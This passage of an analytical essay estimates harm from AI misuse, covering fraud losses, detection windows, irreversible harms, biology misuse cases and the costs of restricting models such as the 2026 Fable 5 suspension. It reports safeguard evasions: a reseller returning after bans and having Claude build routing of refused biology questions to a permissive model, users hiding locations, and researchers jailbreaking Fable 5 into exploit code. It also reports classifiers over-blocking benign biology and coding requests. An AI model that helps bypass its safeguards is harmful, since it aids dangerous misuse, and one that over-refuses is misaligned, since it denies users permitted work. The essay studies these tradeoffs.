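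The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has published a much wider range for losses among people aged 60 and over. They reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the agency estimates their true losses at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, or about 4 to 34 times the reported amount, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. Applying the same multiples to the FBI's $893 million gives $3.8 billion to $30 billion.

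*Five Fraud Stats From 2025* reports that law enforcement agencies believe only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. That would imply an even higher multiple, between 15 and 50, if victims who don't report lost as much as those who do, but they probably lost less. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the FTC's upper estimate of 2024 losses for consumers of all ages was $195.9 billion. That is about 16 times what they reported.

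These totals include familiar scams that got past a provider's filters, scams run on open-weight models, and money that criminals would have stolen without AI, so none of them measures first-wave loss.

### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

Card fraud comes to light partly because victims complain, but many victims of slower scams don't know they are being scammed. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them hadn't realised it was a scam. The dating-app studio tracked which users were starting to suspect they were talking to a bot. Using the detection window from card fraud therefore underestimates the losses from this kind of AI misuse. Late detection can still help people who have already been drawn in, however. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved about $226 million, or $60,000 a person.

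Fraud statistics measure money lost, which leaves out much of the harm from other kinds of misuse. The 3,611 ransomware complaints in the FBI's figures came to only $32 million, or about $9,000 each, but that total normally excludes lost business, staff time and repair costs, and some victims gave no figure. A total in dollars would also leave out the harm to the women whose pictures Grok altered. Assigning a typical fraud loss to every person reached by a propaganda campaign that nobody believed would instead overstate the harm.

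Banks can also recover some stolen money, so comparing fraud losses with harm that nobody can reverse, such as the theft of medical records, makes that harm look too small. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen funds and saved $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%. But that was only about 3% of all losses reported that year, so recovery distorts the overall comparison less than the 58% suggests. Recovery may be rarer still in AI-related fraud, because banks can't recall cryptocurrency payments, and 74% of the losses in those cases involved cryptocurrency, compared with 54% for all complaints.

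Banks that have to refund stolen payments also have more reason than AI providers to pay for a fast search, since AI providers rarely compensate scam victims. Worldline's ten days probably reflect a better-funded search than most AI misuse receives, so using that window underestimates AI losses. This may be less true of misuse that costs the provider money directly, such as copying its model.

AI agents also let attackers do more within each hour of the window, so applying harm rates from older frauds to AI-assisted break-ins would underestimate the harm. But that speed can shorten the window, because an operation that sends 2.36 million messages in two weeks gives a provider more to notice than a clerk who alters one invoice a month.

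Two other differences make the estimate of AI losses too high. AI providers can read whole conversations and update a filter for every user at once, so they should recognise some schemes faster than a bank or an employer. A fraud total also counts everything the criminal took, while the harm due to AI is only the part he couldn't have caused without it. If the studio could have hired enough people to hold half of its conversations, about half of the 18,000 people would have met a fake partner anyway.

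The fraud windows are probably too short for schemes whose victims don't complain, but they may be about right, or even too long, for large, conspicuous operations.

### Estimating what nobody detects

Random audits are the most direct way to estimate undetected misuse. The provider picks accounts at random, including ones that have raised no suspicion, and investigators read enough to decide what each is used for. For schemes like the dating apps, they need to examine whole accounts, or preferably groups of linked accounts.

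As with card payments, though, most of these checks would find nothing. If investigators audit 3,000 accounts and find no abuse, they can be 95% confident that the true share of abusive accounts is below about 0.1%. On a service with ten million accounts, up to about 10,000 could still be abusive.

Checking the odder accounts more often makes better use of investigators' time, as long as the provider adjusts its estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose 100,000 accounts look slightly odd and 9.9 million look ordinary, and investigators audit 2,000 from each group. Each abusive account they find then represents 50 abusive accounts in the odd group or 4,950 in the ordinary group. If they find ten in the odd group and one in the ordinary group, the estimate is 500 + 4,950 = 5,450 abusive accounts. About nine-tenths of that total comes from the one ordinary account, so the provider would need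 to audit many more ordinary accounts before relying on the estimate.

A cheaper method compares two independent ways of finding misuse. Biologists call it capture-recapture and use it to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose a provider's monitoring finds 60 fraud groups in a year, outside tips identify 40, and 12 groups are on both lists. Monitoring found 12 of the 40 groups in the tips, or 30%. If it found 30% of all groups, the total is

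60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different groups, so 112 are on neither. Because only 12 groups are on both lists, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 115 to 285.

The larger danger is that the two sources aren't independent. Suppose there are 80 careless groups and 420 careful ones. Monitoring finds 40% of the careless groups and about 7% of the careful ones, while tips find 35% and about 3%. The expected counts are again 60, 40 and 12, but the true total is 500. The method underestimates the total because careless groups tend to appear on both lists. It can also overestimate the total, for instance if the provider bans a group before any outsider can report it.

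Providers may already have the data to try this. Anthropic found the 832 hacking accounts in its study using both automated safeguards and its own investigators, and it could publish how many each found separately. But its investigators probably start from automated flags fairly often, so outside tips would make a better second source.

Without audits or a second source, a provider can easily overrate its own detectors. Suppose 1,000 accounts are abusive. The detector flags 300 of them, investigators confirm those, and complaints expose another 20. The detector caught 300 of the 320 abusive accounts the provider knows about, so it appears to catch 94% of abuse when it really catches 30%.

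Prati and de Faria also point out that when a category has no confirmed cases, its detection rate is zero divided by zero, which standard software often displays as 0% or 100%. They recommend showing no value. For novel misuse, that would mean leaving the rate blank until somebody confirms the first case.

### The ranges together

Each range below comes from changing one parameter while holding the others fixed, so the full uncertainty is wider. The figures for single-event misuse and fraud groups are purely illustrative.

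| Quantity | Fixed assumptions | Range | Parameter that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached by one steady scam | 1,800 new people a day, no shortage of victims | 1,800 to 650,000 | Exposure window, from 1 day to 12 months |
| Money lost to the same scam | Ten-day window, 18,000 people reached | $45,000 to $5.4 million | How many people pay, and how much |
| Organisations entered in one series of bursts | A new victim every 1.8 days | 1 to about 200 | Exposure window, from 1 day to 12 months |
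| Organisations whose data the attacker takes | Ten-day window, six break-ins | 6 to about 200 | Whether one victim holds data for many others |
| Expected yearly loss from a single event | 20 attempts a year, $10 billion of damage | $20 million to $1.8 billion | Chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.01% to 1% |
| AI-related fraud reported or likely in the US, 2025 | $893 million reported to the FBI | $0.9 billion to $30 billion | Share of losses that victims report |
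| Fraud groups active on one service | 60 found by monitoring, 40 by tips, 12 by both | 200 to 500 | Whether both sources miss the same careful groups |

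## Which harms cannot be undone

The estimates so far count people, dollars and break-ins, but they don't distinguish losses that someone can later make up for from losses that last. The difference matters to any provider that expects to recognise some misuse late. Most harms are partly reversible, so asking whether a harm is reversible doesn't help much. A hospital hit by ransomware can restore its files from backups, but it can't undo the weeks patients waited after their operations were cancelled.

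Four tests are more informative:

- How much of the loss can anyone restore?
- Does the harm spread or copy itself after the provider has blocked the user?
- How much damage can one success do?
- Can anyone compensate the victim?

Compensating a victim does not always undo the harm. If a bank refunds a scam victim and the thief keeps the money, the bank bears the loss instead.

The table applies the tests to eight harms. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

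| Harm | Restoration | Spread after the block | Damage from one success | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | Partial, and best in the first days | None | From a few dollars to many millions | Often possible |
| Leaked personal data | Card numbers yes, life histories no | By resale and reposting | Tens of millions of people | Small sums at most |
| Sexual images made without consent | Some public copies come down | By reposting | Usually one person, perhaps for years | Poor |
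| Stolen model outputs | None once another model has learned from them | If the copier publishes its model | Much of one company's lead, plus misuse of the copy | Possible for the commercial loss |
| Disclosed software flaw | Software yes, secrecy no | Until owners install the repair | Every unrepaired machine | Rare |
| Sabotage of infrastructure | Mostly, in hours to years | Usually none | A city or region | Good for property, poor for injuries |
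| Death | None | None | From one person to many | Only money for the family |
| Engineered outbreak | None for the dead | By infection | Possibly millions of people | None on that scale |

### Money, records and machines

Stolen money is the easiest loss to restore, although many fraud victims get back only part of it or nothing. The harm from leaked data is harder to undo. The data thieves in Anthropic's September report took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. Banks can replace cards within days, but few governments would issue hundreds of thousands of new identity numbers, and personal details such as dates of birth can't be changed.

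One of the thieves also ran a shop for stolen card records, with a map of the victims' addresses, and had combined several French leaks into a searchable service. Banning him from Claude doesn't delete the data his customers already have. There is also no realistic way to compensate everyone. At an airline, the thieves reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Paying 30 million passengers $10 each would cost $300 million, and $10 would not help a woman whose violent former husband had found her travel plans.

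A company also cannot take back its model's answers once someone has trained another model on them. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers in training three versions of its Qwen models. A court could put a price on the commercial loss, but in Anthropic's own experiments, copying could also help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied answers contained little about either.

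As with the zero-day flaws described earlier, repairing the software doesn't make a published flaw secret again.

Sabotage can often be undone. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. If the attackers had destroyed large transformers, replacing them could have taken a year or more. In Anthropic's report, the thieves who targeted an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes, though nothing suggests that they did. Resetting a charger would be simple, but if one overheated and started a fire that killed someone, the harm would belong in the table's row for death instead of the one for sabotage.

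### Pictures that come back

When an AI company stops its model from undressing people in pictures, it prevents new images but doesn't remove existing ones, such as the millions that Grok had already posted. Anyone who saved one can post it again.

Whether a picture dies out depends on how quickly people repost it and how quickly websites take it down. Suppose each copy inspires k new copies, on average, before a website removes it. If k is below 1, the expected total number of copies, including the original, is

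1 / (1 − k)

If k is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Suppose people repost each copy once every four days while it is online.

| Time before removal | k | Expected total copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 2 days | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 days | 0.75 | 4 |
| 4 days or more | 1 or more | No limit |

America's Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. In the example, that would keep the total at two copies if she could report each one immediately. If she needed two days to find each one, it would stay up for four days, and new copies might keep appearing indefinitely. Platforms can do better by storing a digital fingerprint of a removed picture and blocking uploads that match it, but this doesn't affect copies in private messages or on people's hard drives.

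Real images of child sexual abuse often reappear online after they are reported. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which searches the web for such images, reported in 2021 that nearly half of the images in its removal notices were ones it had already flagged to the same company. In the centre's 2017 survey of 150 survivors, nearly 70% said they constantly worried that somebody who had seen the images would recognise them. Those images recorded real abuse, so the figures may overstate the harm from a generated picture. But people shown in generated pictures may also fear being recognised, since an employer or classmate may not know that a model made the picture.

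### A banned account and a school shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 people injured, and The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) later put the number at 27.

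OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so the company closed the account without telling the police. She opened another one, despite a system meant to recognise banned users who return. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public.

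Detect-then-block worked as intended on the user's first account, about eight months before anyone died. But the ban didn't change what she intended, and it didn't keep her from using the tool again. If the fear is that someone will be killed, somebody may have to intervene with the person, which usually means telling the police.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not referring the Tumbler Ridge shooter to police before the attack. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It also argues that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested either claim, and the second depends on what the police would have found and been able to do months beforehand.

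Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its current rules. The company had loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to name a target, a method and a time before reviewers can judge the danger imminent. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how trained staff review flagged conversations in context and pass the most serious cases to deeper investigation. Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police, which the province's premier, David Eby, called "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

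If a provider uses looser criteria for reporting users, it will catch more attackers but also send the police to more people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack somebody. If it reports all 10,000, the police get 2,000 reports for each attacker. If it reports only the 100 most alarming, and one of those belongs to an attacker, the police can investigate each report properly, but four attackers go unreported. No criteria avoid both problems, and the provider won't learn which people it should have reported until after an attack.

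It is also unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. The Canadian Press describes Mother Jones articles, one based on unnamed sources, which say that the chatbot advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to release the conversations on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives. The logs may show what help she received, but they can't show whether she would have attacked without it.

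Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims against the company and Altman. This is an unusually good case for compensation because OpenAI can afford to pay damages, and the province says any money it wins would go towards supporting the town, including a new school. But no court decision can restore the lives of the people who died.

### Biologists who hid where they were

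In the five biological cases in Anthropic's September report, users concealed their locations to get around the company's regional restrictions and worked on research that could be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that these users intended harm, so the cases count only as possible misuse.

| Subject of the research | What Anthropic's classifiers did | What Claude still helped with |
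|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Blocked a grant application | Later editing of research documents |
| Bird flu | Blocked this type of work on stronger models | Planning, data analysis and editing on weaker models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Allowed the request | A complete grant application |
| Animal venoms | Mostly allowed the work | A catalogue of venom components and software for designing new ones |
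| Toxins | Mostly allowed the work | Computer redesign and progress reports |

The chikungunya application proposed research at a military institute to make the virus more dangerous. The classifier had blocked every exchange about it, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's operator was the reseller who returned within days of a ban in May 2026, even though Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the customers' locations.

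The operator then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. A classifier that looks for dangerous biology is unlikely to flag a programming task. The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through services that don't keep their data, so offline monitoring can't review their exchanges.

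In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two gave mainly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model could have given. The company was assessing its own product, but its judgement is plausible for those two models.

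Anthropic's account is less reassuring about the application on the smallpox family of viruses, because the far more capable Opus 5 drafted all of it, including the central hypothesis, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to understand how to weaken such viruses. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen them.

Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so it let through the venom and toxin work, in which experts were studying new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins vague in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, but scientists also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as a pending patent.

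Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow beneficial expert work while blocking harmful expert work, because the two differ in intent, which the request doesn't reveal. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access. It doesn't regard the five cases as a sign that Claude is about to cause a biological attack. The cases do give less reason to expect a ban to delay harmful research much, since research takes months and this operator returned within days.

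### How many people catch a disease before anyone notices

If somebody did release an engineered pathogen, the AI provider's monitoring would no longer determine the exposure window. Doctors and laboratories would have to notice the disease. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, give an approximate formula for the number of infections by then:

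C = d × R₀^g / p

Here p is the chance that the system detects an infected person, d is the number of detections needed to raise the alarm, R₀ is the number of others each case infects, and g is the delay in generations, or rounds of infection. Suppose a hospital system detects 5% of infected people, needs five detections, and takes two generations to raise the alarm, while each case infects 2.5 others. Then C is 5 × 2.5² / 0.05, or 625 people. Testing twice as many of the infected would halve that number. One more generation of delay would instead raise it from 625 to about 1,560.

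Liu and colleagues estimate that about 3,400 people in Wuhan had caught COVID-19 when the authorities identified the virus. Routine testing of hospital patients with severe symptoms would have detected the outbreak only three days earlier, at about 2,300 infections. Testing sewage would have taken longer than the authorities did, because a few infected people are hard to detect in the waste of a large district. Sewage testing works better in small communities and for diseases such as polio that many people carry without symptoms. HIV can spread for years before anyone falls ill, and hospital monitoring could have detected it 110 weeks earlier.

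A new influenza could also spread unnoticed in the United States. *Rapid risk assessment to address emerging concerns of HPAI* estimates that any one case has about a 1.3% chance of being detected if the illness is no worse than seasonal flu. The chance of confirming at least one case would reach 95% only after 233 cases. By the same arithmetic, it would reach 50% after about 53. A more severe flu would send more people to the doctor, so doctors should detect it sooner.

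The delay before detection can be much longer outside a model, as it was in the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2026 Ebola outbreak. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May, but in August the World Health Organization said genetic evidence put its start in February (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). Doctors had mistaken early cases for malaria and typhoid, and the first Ebola tests were for a more common type of the virus. By 10 August there were 4,200 confirmed cases and more than 1,900 deaths. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reported in September that experts were still debating the start date, so the delay may have been longer than three months.

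That outbreak was natural, and it spread in a region with armed groups and unpaid health workers. An attacker could choose a place with better or worse hospitals. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) simulated outbreaks in different places and the testing of wastewater from international flights at 20 large airports. When a respiratory virus started with 20 infected people, it was first detected after an average of 14 days if they were in Geneva and 67 days if they were in Kalemie, in eastern Congo. In both cases, only a few dozen infected people had typically reached other countries by then. The rest of the world would therefore get a similar warning, but the outbreak in Kalemie would be much larger by the time it was detected.

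If the airports become twice as likely to detect each infected traveller, they notice a growing epidemic only one doubling time sooner, because they need half as many infected travellers before they notice. With the researchers' basic assumptions, one doubling time is about three and a half days. Likewise, if a misuse detector becomes twice as likely to catch each case of a scam that is doubling, it detects the scam only one doubling time sooner.

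A pathogen with a long symptomless period would be harder still. Will Bradshaw of the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for unknown pathogens by sequencing genetic material, doubts that anyone would detect such a "stealth" pathogen early enough to suppress it. He thinks detection would still bring major benefits after one person in 1,000, or even one in 100, had been infected. Worldwide, that would be about 8 million or 80 million people.

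### What a late warning can save

Bradshaw's optimism is reasonable because most of the people who would eventually catch the disease are still uninfected at that point. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulates what would have happened if England had brought in its first restrictions earlier. Starting one week earlier would have reduced deaths by 1 June 2020 from 46,000 to about 12,000, and starting two weeks earlier would have reduced them to about 3,000. Some of the deaths avoided by that date might only have been postponed, but postponing an infection gives doctors time to find better treatments.

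Slower diseases allow more time to respond. *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* estimates that acting four weeks sooner in Sierra Leone's 2014–2016 epidemic would have halved both the costs and the loss of health. Its median estimate of deaths avoided, about 8,800, is more than twice the number of deaths officially recorded in the country, so the estimated halving is probably more reliable than the estimated number of deaths avoided.

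*Economic Impacts of Initiating Vaccination at 3 Months vs. 6 Months* estimates that a severe influenza pandemic would kill 2.1 million Americans without a vaccine. A mediocre vaccine available after three months would save more lives than a very good one after six. Three months is also roughly how long the Congolese outbreak went unrecognised.

Liu and colleagues point out that a warning saves lives only if people act on it. The virus in Congo's outbreak had no approved vaccine or treatment, and by August health workers were still struggling to catch up. Detection has great value even for an outbreak, but it may come too late to prevent hundreds or thousands of deaths.

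### Small permanent harms and large repairable ones

Severity matters at least as much as permanence in deciding how much to restrict a model, because many irreversible harms are minor and preventing all of them would require extensive restrictions. For example, a student can use a chatbot to write a cruel message that the recipient can't unread, but that wouldn't justify requiring identity checks for every writing tool.

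If L is the loss and s is the share that anyone can restore, the permanent loss is

L × (1 − s)

Suppose criminals leak 10,000 email addresses from a gardening newsletter, and each leaked address leads to $2 of harm through extra spam. Nobody can undo that harm, so the permanent loss is $20,000. Another group steals $50 million from a pension fund, and the police recover 60% of it. The permanent loss is $20 million, a thousand times as much, even though the theft was more reversible. A provider that could build only one detector should build it for the pension theft.

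The objection holds for the newsletter, but small harms can add up. An altered photograph may embarrass its subject for an afternoon or lose her a job, and Grok made millions of them. Each additional victim is humiliated as much as the first, unlike an insurer's customers, who each bear only a small share of the cost of a fire.

Severity is hard to judge early when harm spreads. A new virus that has infected 20 people may have done less damage so far than a bad road accident. The doctor who sees the first patient can't yet measure the loss, and an AI provider deciding how to treat a request about viruses has even less information. Any estimate of severity for a pathogen, a leaked database or a picture that people keep reposting has to include the harm still to come, whereas the loss so far is a fair guide for a stolen payment.

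## What restrictions in advance prevent, and what they cost

A provider that expects severe or permanent harm can restrict its model before anyone misuses it, but some honest users will then lose answers they needed. The break-even rule compares the two: a restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more first-wave loss, on average, than it costs legitimate users. In symbols, the provider should restrict if

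e × L > N × c

where L is the expected first-wave loss per year without the restriction, e is the share of it that the restriction prevents, N is the number of legitimate users affected and c is the average cost to each. Misusers who switch to an open-weight model lower e.

### The rule applied to a scam and an epidemic

Suppose 50 rental scams a year each take $120,000 in deposits from tenants before the provider stops them, for a total of $6 million. The provider considers asking everyone who writes a property advertisement for proof of identity. This would prevent only 40% of the loss, or $2.4 million, because some scammers would borrow an identity and others would switch to another model. A million honest people also write such advertisements each year. The check takes each of them ten minutes, worth $3.33 at $20 an hour, and the 3% who fail it or give up lose another $20. Honest users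 would lose $3.9 million in total, so the provider should rely on detection instead. If banks could recover some of the deposits, the check would be even harder to justify because it would prevent less loss.

A narrower check could still be worthwhile. Checking only new accounts that advertise flats in several cities might affect 20,000 honest people and cost them about $79,000 in total. If it prevented only a quarter of the loss, it would save $1.5 million.

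In the earlier example of a rare and grave misuse, people make 20 attempts a year to cause an epidemic. Suppose the provider blocks advanced biology for everyone it hasn't vetted, and this halves the expected loss. The block costs 200,000 honest biologists $1,000 each a year, or $200 million in total.

| Damage from one success | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss prevented per year | Worth $200 million? |
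|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $10 million | No |
| $10 billion | 1% | $910 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $91 billion | Yes |

With damage of $10 billion, the block becomes worth its cost when the chance of success reaches about 0.2%. Nobody knows whether the real chance is above or below that. The cost is uncertain too. If the block delayed useful drugs and so cost $10,000 per biologist, the total would be $2 billion, and the block would be worth it only in the last row. Supporters and opponents of the block are both relying on a guess about very rare events.

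### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

The rule also applies to single requests. Let π be the chance that a request is abusive, H the expected harm from answering an abusive one, and c the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing is worthwhile if π × H is greater than (1 − π) × c, which means that

π > c / (c + H)

If c is $5 and H is $1,000, the filter should refuse any request with more than about a 1-in-200 chance of being abusive. If an answer would add a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion epidemic, H is $10,000 and the threshold falls to 1 in 2,000. The filter would then refuse requests just above that threshold, even though nearly all of them come from honest people.

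Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that the company sets its classifiers to block even though it knows they are likely to be benign. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The company gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. A weaker model answers the blocked requests, so users lose less from a false alarm than they would if the request were refused outright.

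The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the classifier's boundary, where the blocked requests are harmless. He would have to get all the way through the margin to get help with a real attack.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions initially blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic, and because dangerous and useful work often look alike. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

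In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, and biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Most of what the first version blocked was therefore material Anthropic later thought it could allow, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Holding back the whole model until the classifier was ready would have delayed its general release by weeks or months. The wide margin let programmers have the model early, but it served nurses with clinical questions poorly. The updated classifier still blocked professional virologists and drug designers.

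### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations. Three days later the US government applied export controls to both. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it.

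Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. Finding such flaws is also routine work for people who defend software. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had got into the safety margin but not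 past it.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access on 1 July.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. If weaker models could do everything the technique unlocked, the classifier prevented almost no harm while hindering honest programmers, so it fails the break-even test. It may still have been worthwhile if it was needed to get the controls lifted, or as protection against someone extending the technique.

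The argument that the halt was prudent starts from Anthropic's judgment, reported in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for public release. If people could easily bypass the safeguards that distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, the public had access to something close to Mythos 5, and the danger was foreseeable. Officials who had just heard of one bypass couldn't be sure it was the only one. Waiting is also most valuable when new information will arrive soon, and testers could learn a lot within days.

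Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. Thousands of hours of testing before release had found no universal jailbreak, and the company had said from the start that narrower ones would probably be found. It argued that if every model were held to a standard under which one narrow bypass justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, new releases by every leading developer would essentially halt. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process. The letter it received didn't explain the government's concern in any detail.

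A rough calculation suggests how large the danger had to be to justify the suspension. Suppose the suspension cost 200 million people 50 cents each, since they could still use older models, for a total of $100 million. If there was a 1% chance that the bypass would lead to another that exposed all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, the suspension was worthwhile only if the second bypass would have done at least $10 billion of damage before Anthropic could fix it.

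A halt of a few days seems defensible, because officials had reason to check the company's claims for themselves. The public evidence gives much less support for keeping the model from everyone for 18 days. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and anyone with access to those models could have quickly tested that claim. Still, Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have known something they didn't publish.

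Anthropic later relaxed the restriction at the centre of the dispute. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says the next version is allowed to help any user find software flaws, but not develop exploits for them. Partly as a result, the cyber safeguards interrupt users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often. This makes the June halt look more disproportionate in hindsight, but by the time of the change defenders had had a few more months to repair their software, so the same ability may have been less dangerous than in June.

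### Letting in people who can prove who they are

Providers have several ways to restrict a model less bluntly than by suspending it.

| Tool | What it stops | Who is turned away | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Strangers using the most dangerous abilities | Freelancers, new firms and small laboratories | An approved user misuses the model, or a thief takes over the account |
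| Staged release | Widespread misuse while safeguards are still weak | Everyone outside the first group | The first users don't behave like abusers |
| Limits on new accounts | Mass use through disposable accounts | New customers with heavy or urgent work | Abusers buy old accounts or open more new ones |
| Identity checks | Easy return after a ban | People without an accepted document | Abusers borrow or buy identities |
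| Delayed answers | Misuse that a reviewer would recognise | Anyone who needs an answer quickly | The request looks innocent, or the misuser can wait |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on the user's level of access. When asked to write a working exploit for a published flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a harmless alternative, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, it writes the exploit but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group for authorised testing, will also run it against a live website.

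OpenAI reviews each application and doesn't let approved customers resell their access or build it into products for others. These rules keep the number of users small enough to monitor, but a hospital that relies on an outside security product can't benefit through that product.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
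|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations, with up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

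A freelance tester can therefore get help confirming a flaw but not developing exploits, however skilled she is. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and supply a recent piece of work or a client's reference. A good firm founded six months ago would not meet these requirements. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can keep using the ordinary models and apply again after seven days.

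Anthropic's terms also address theft by requiring organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. The data thieves described earlier used one stolen key for about three weeks, so weekly replacement might have spared the later victims, unless the thieves could steal the new key too.

The biology programmes place stricter requirements on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must prove their identity, describe research that fits their mission, and name someone responsible for insider threats. They must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third-party claims if someone breaks the terms, though this protects third parties only as far as the organisation can pay.

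Checks like these are good at excluding a lone amateur with a false story, but they are much weaker against experts like those in Anthropic's biological cases. Staff at a state laboratory whose stated mission is public health have real degrees, a real employer and a plausible purpose. Vetting still gives investigators a named person and an institution to question if something looks wrong later.

Honest scientists have meanwhile had to wait. In August Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in its own biology programme.

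### Release in stages, limits on new accounts and identity checks

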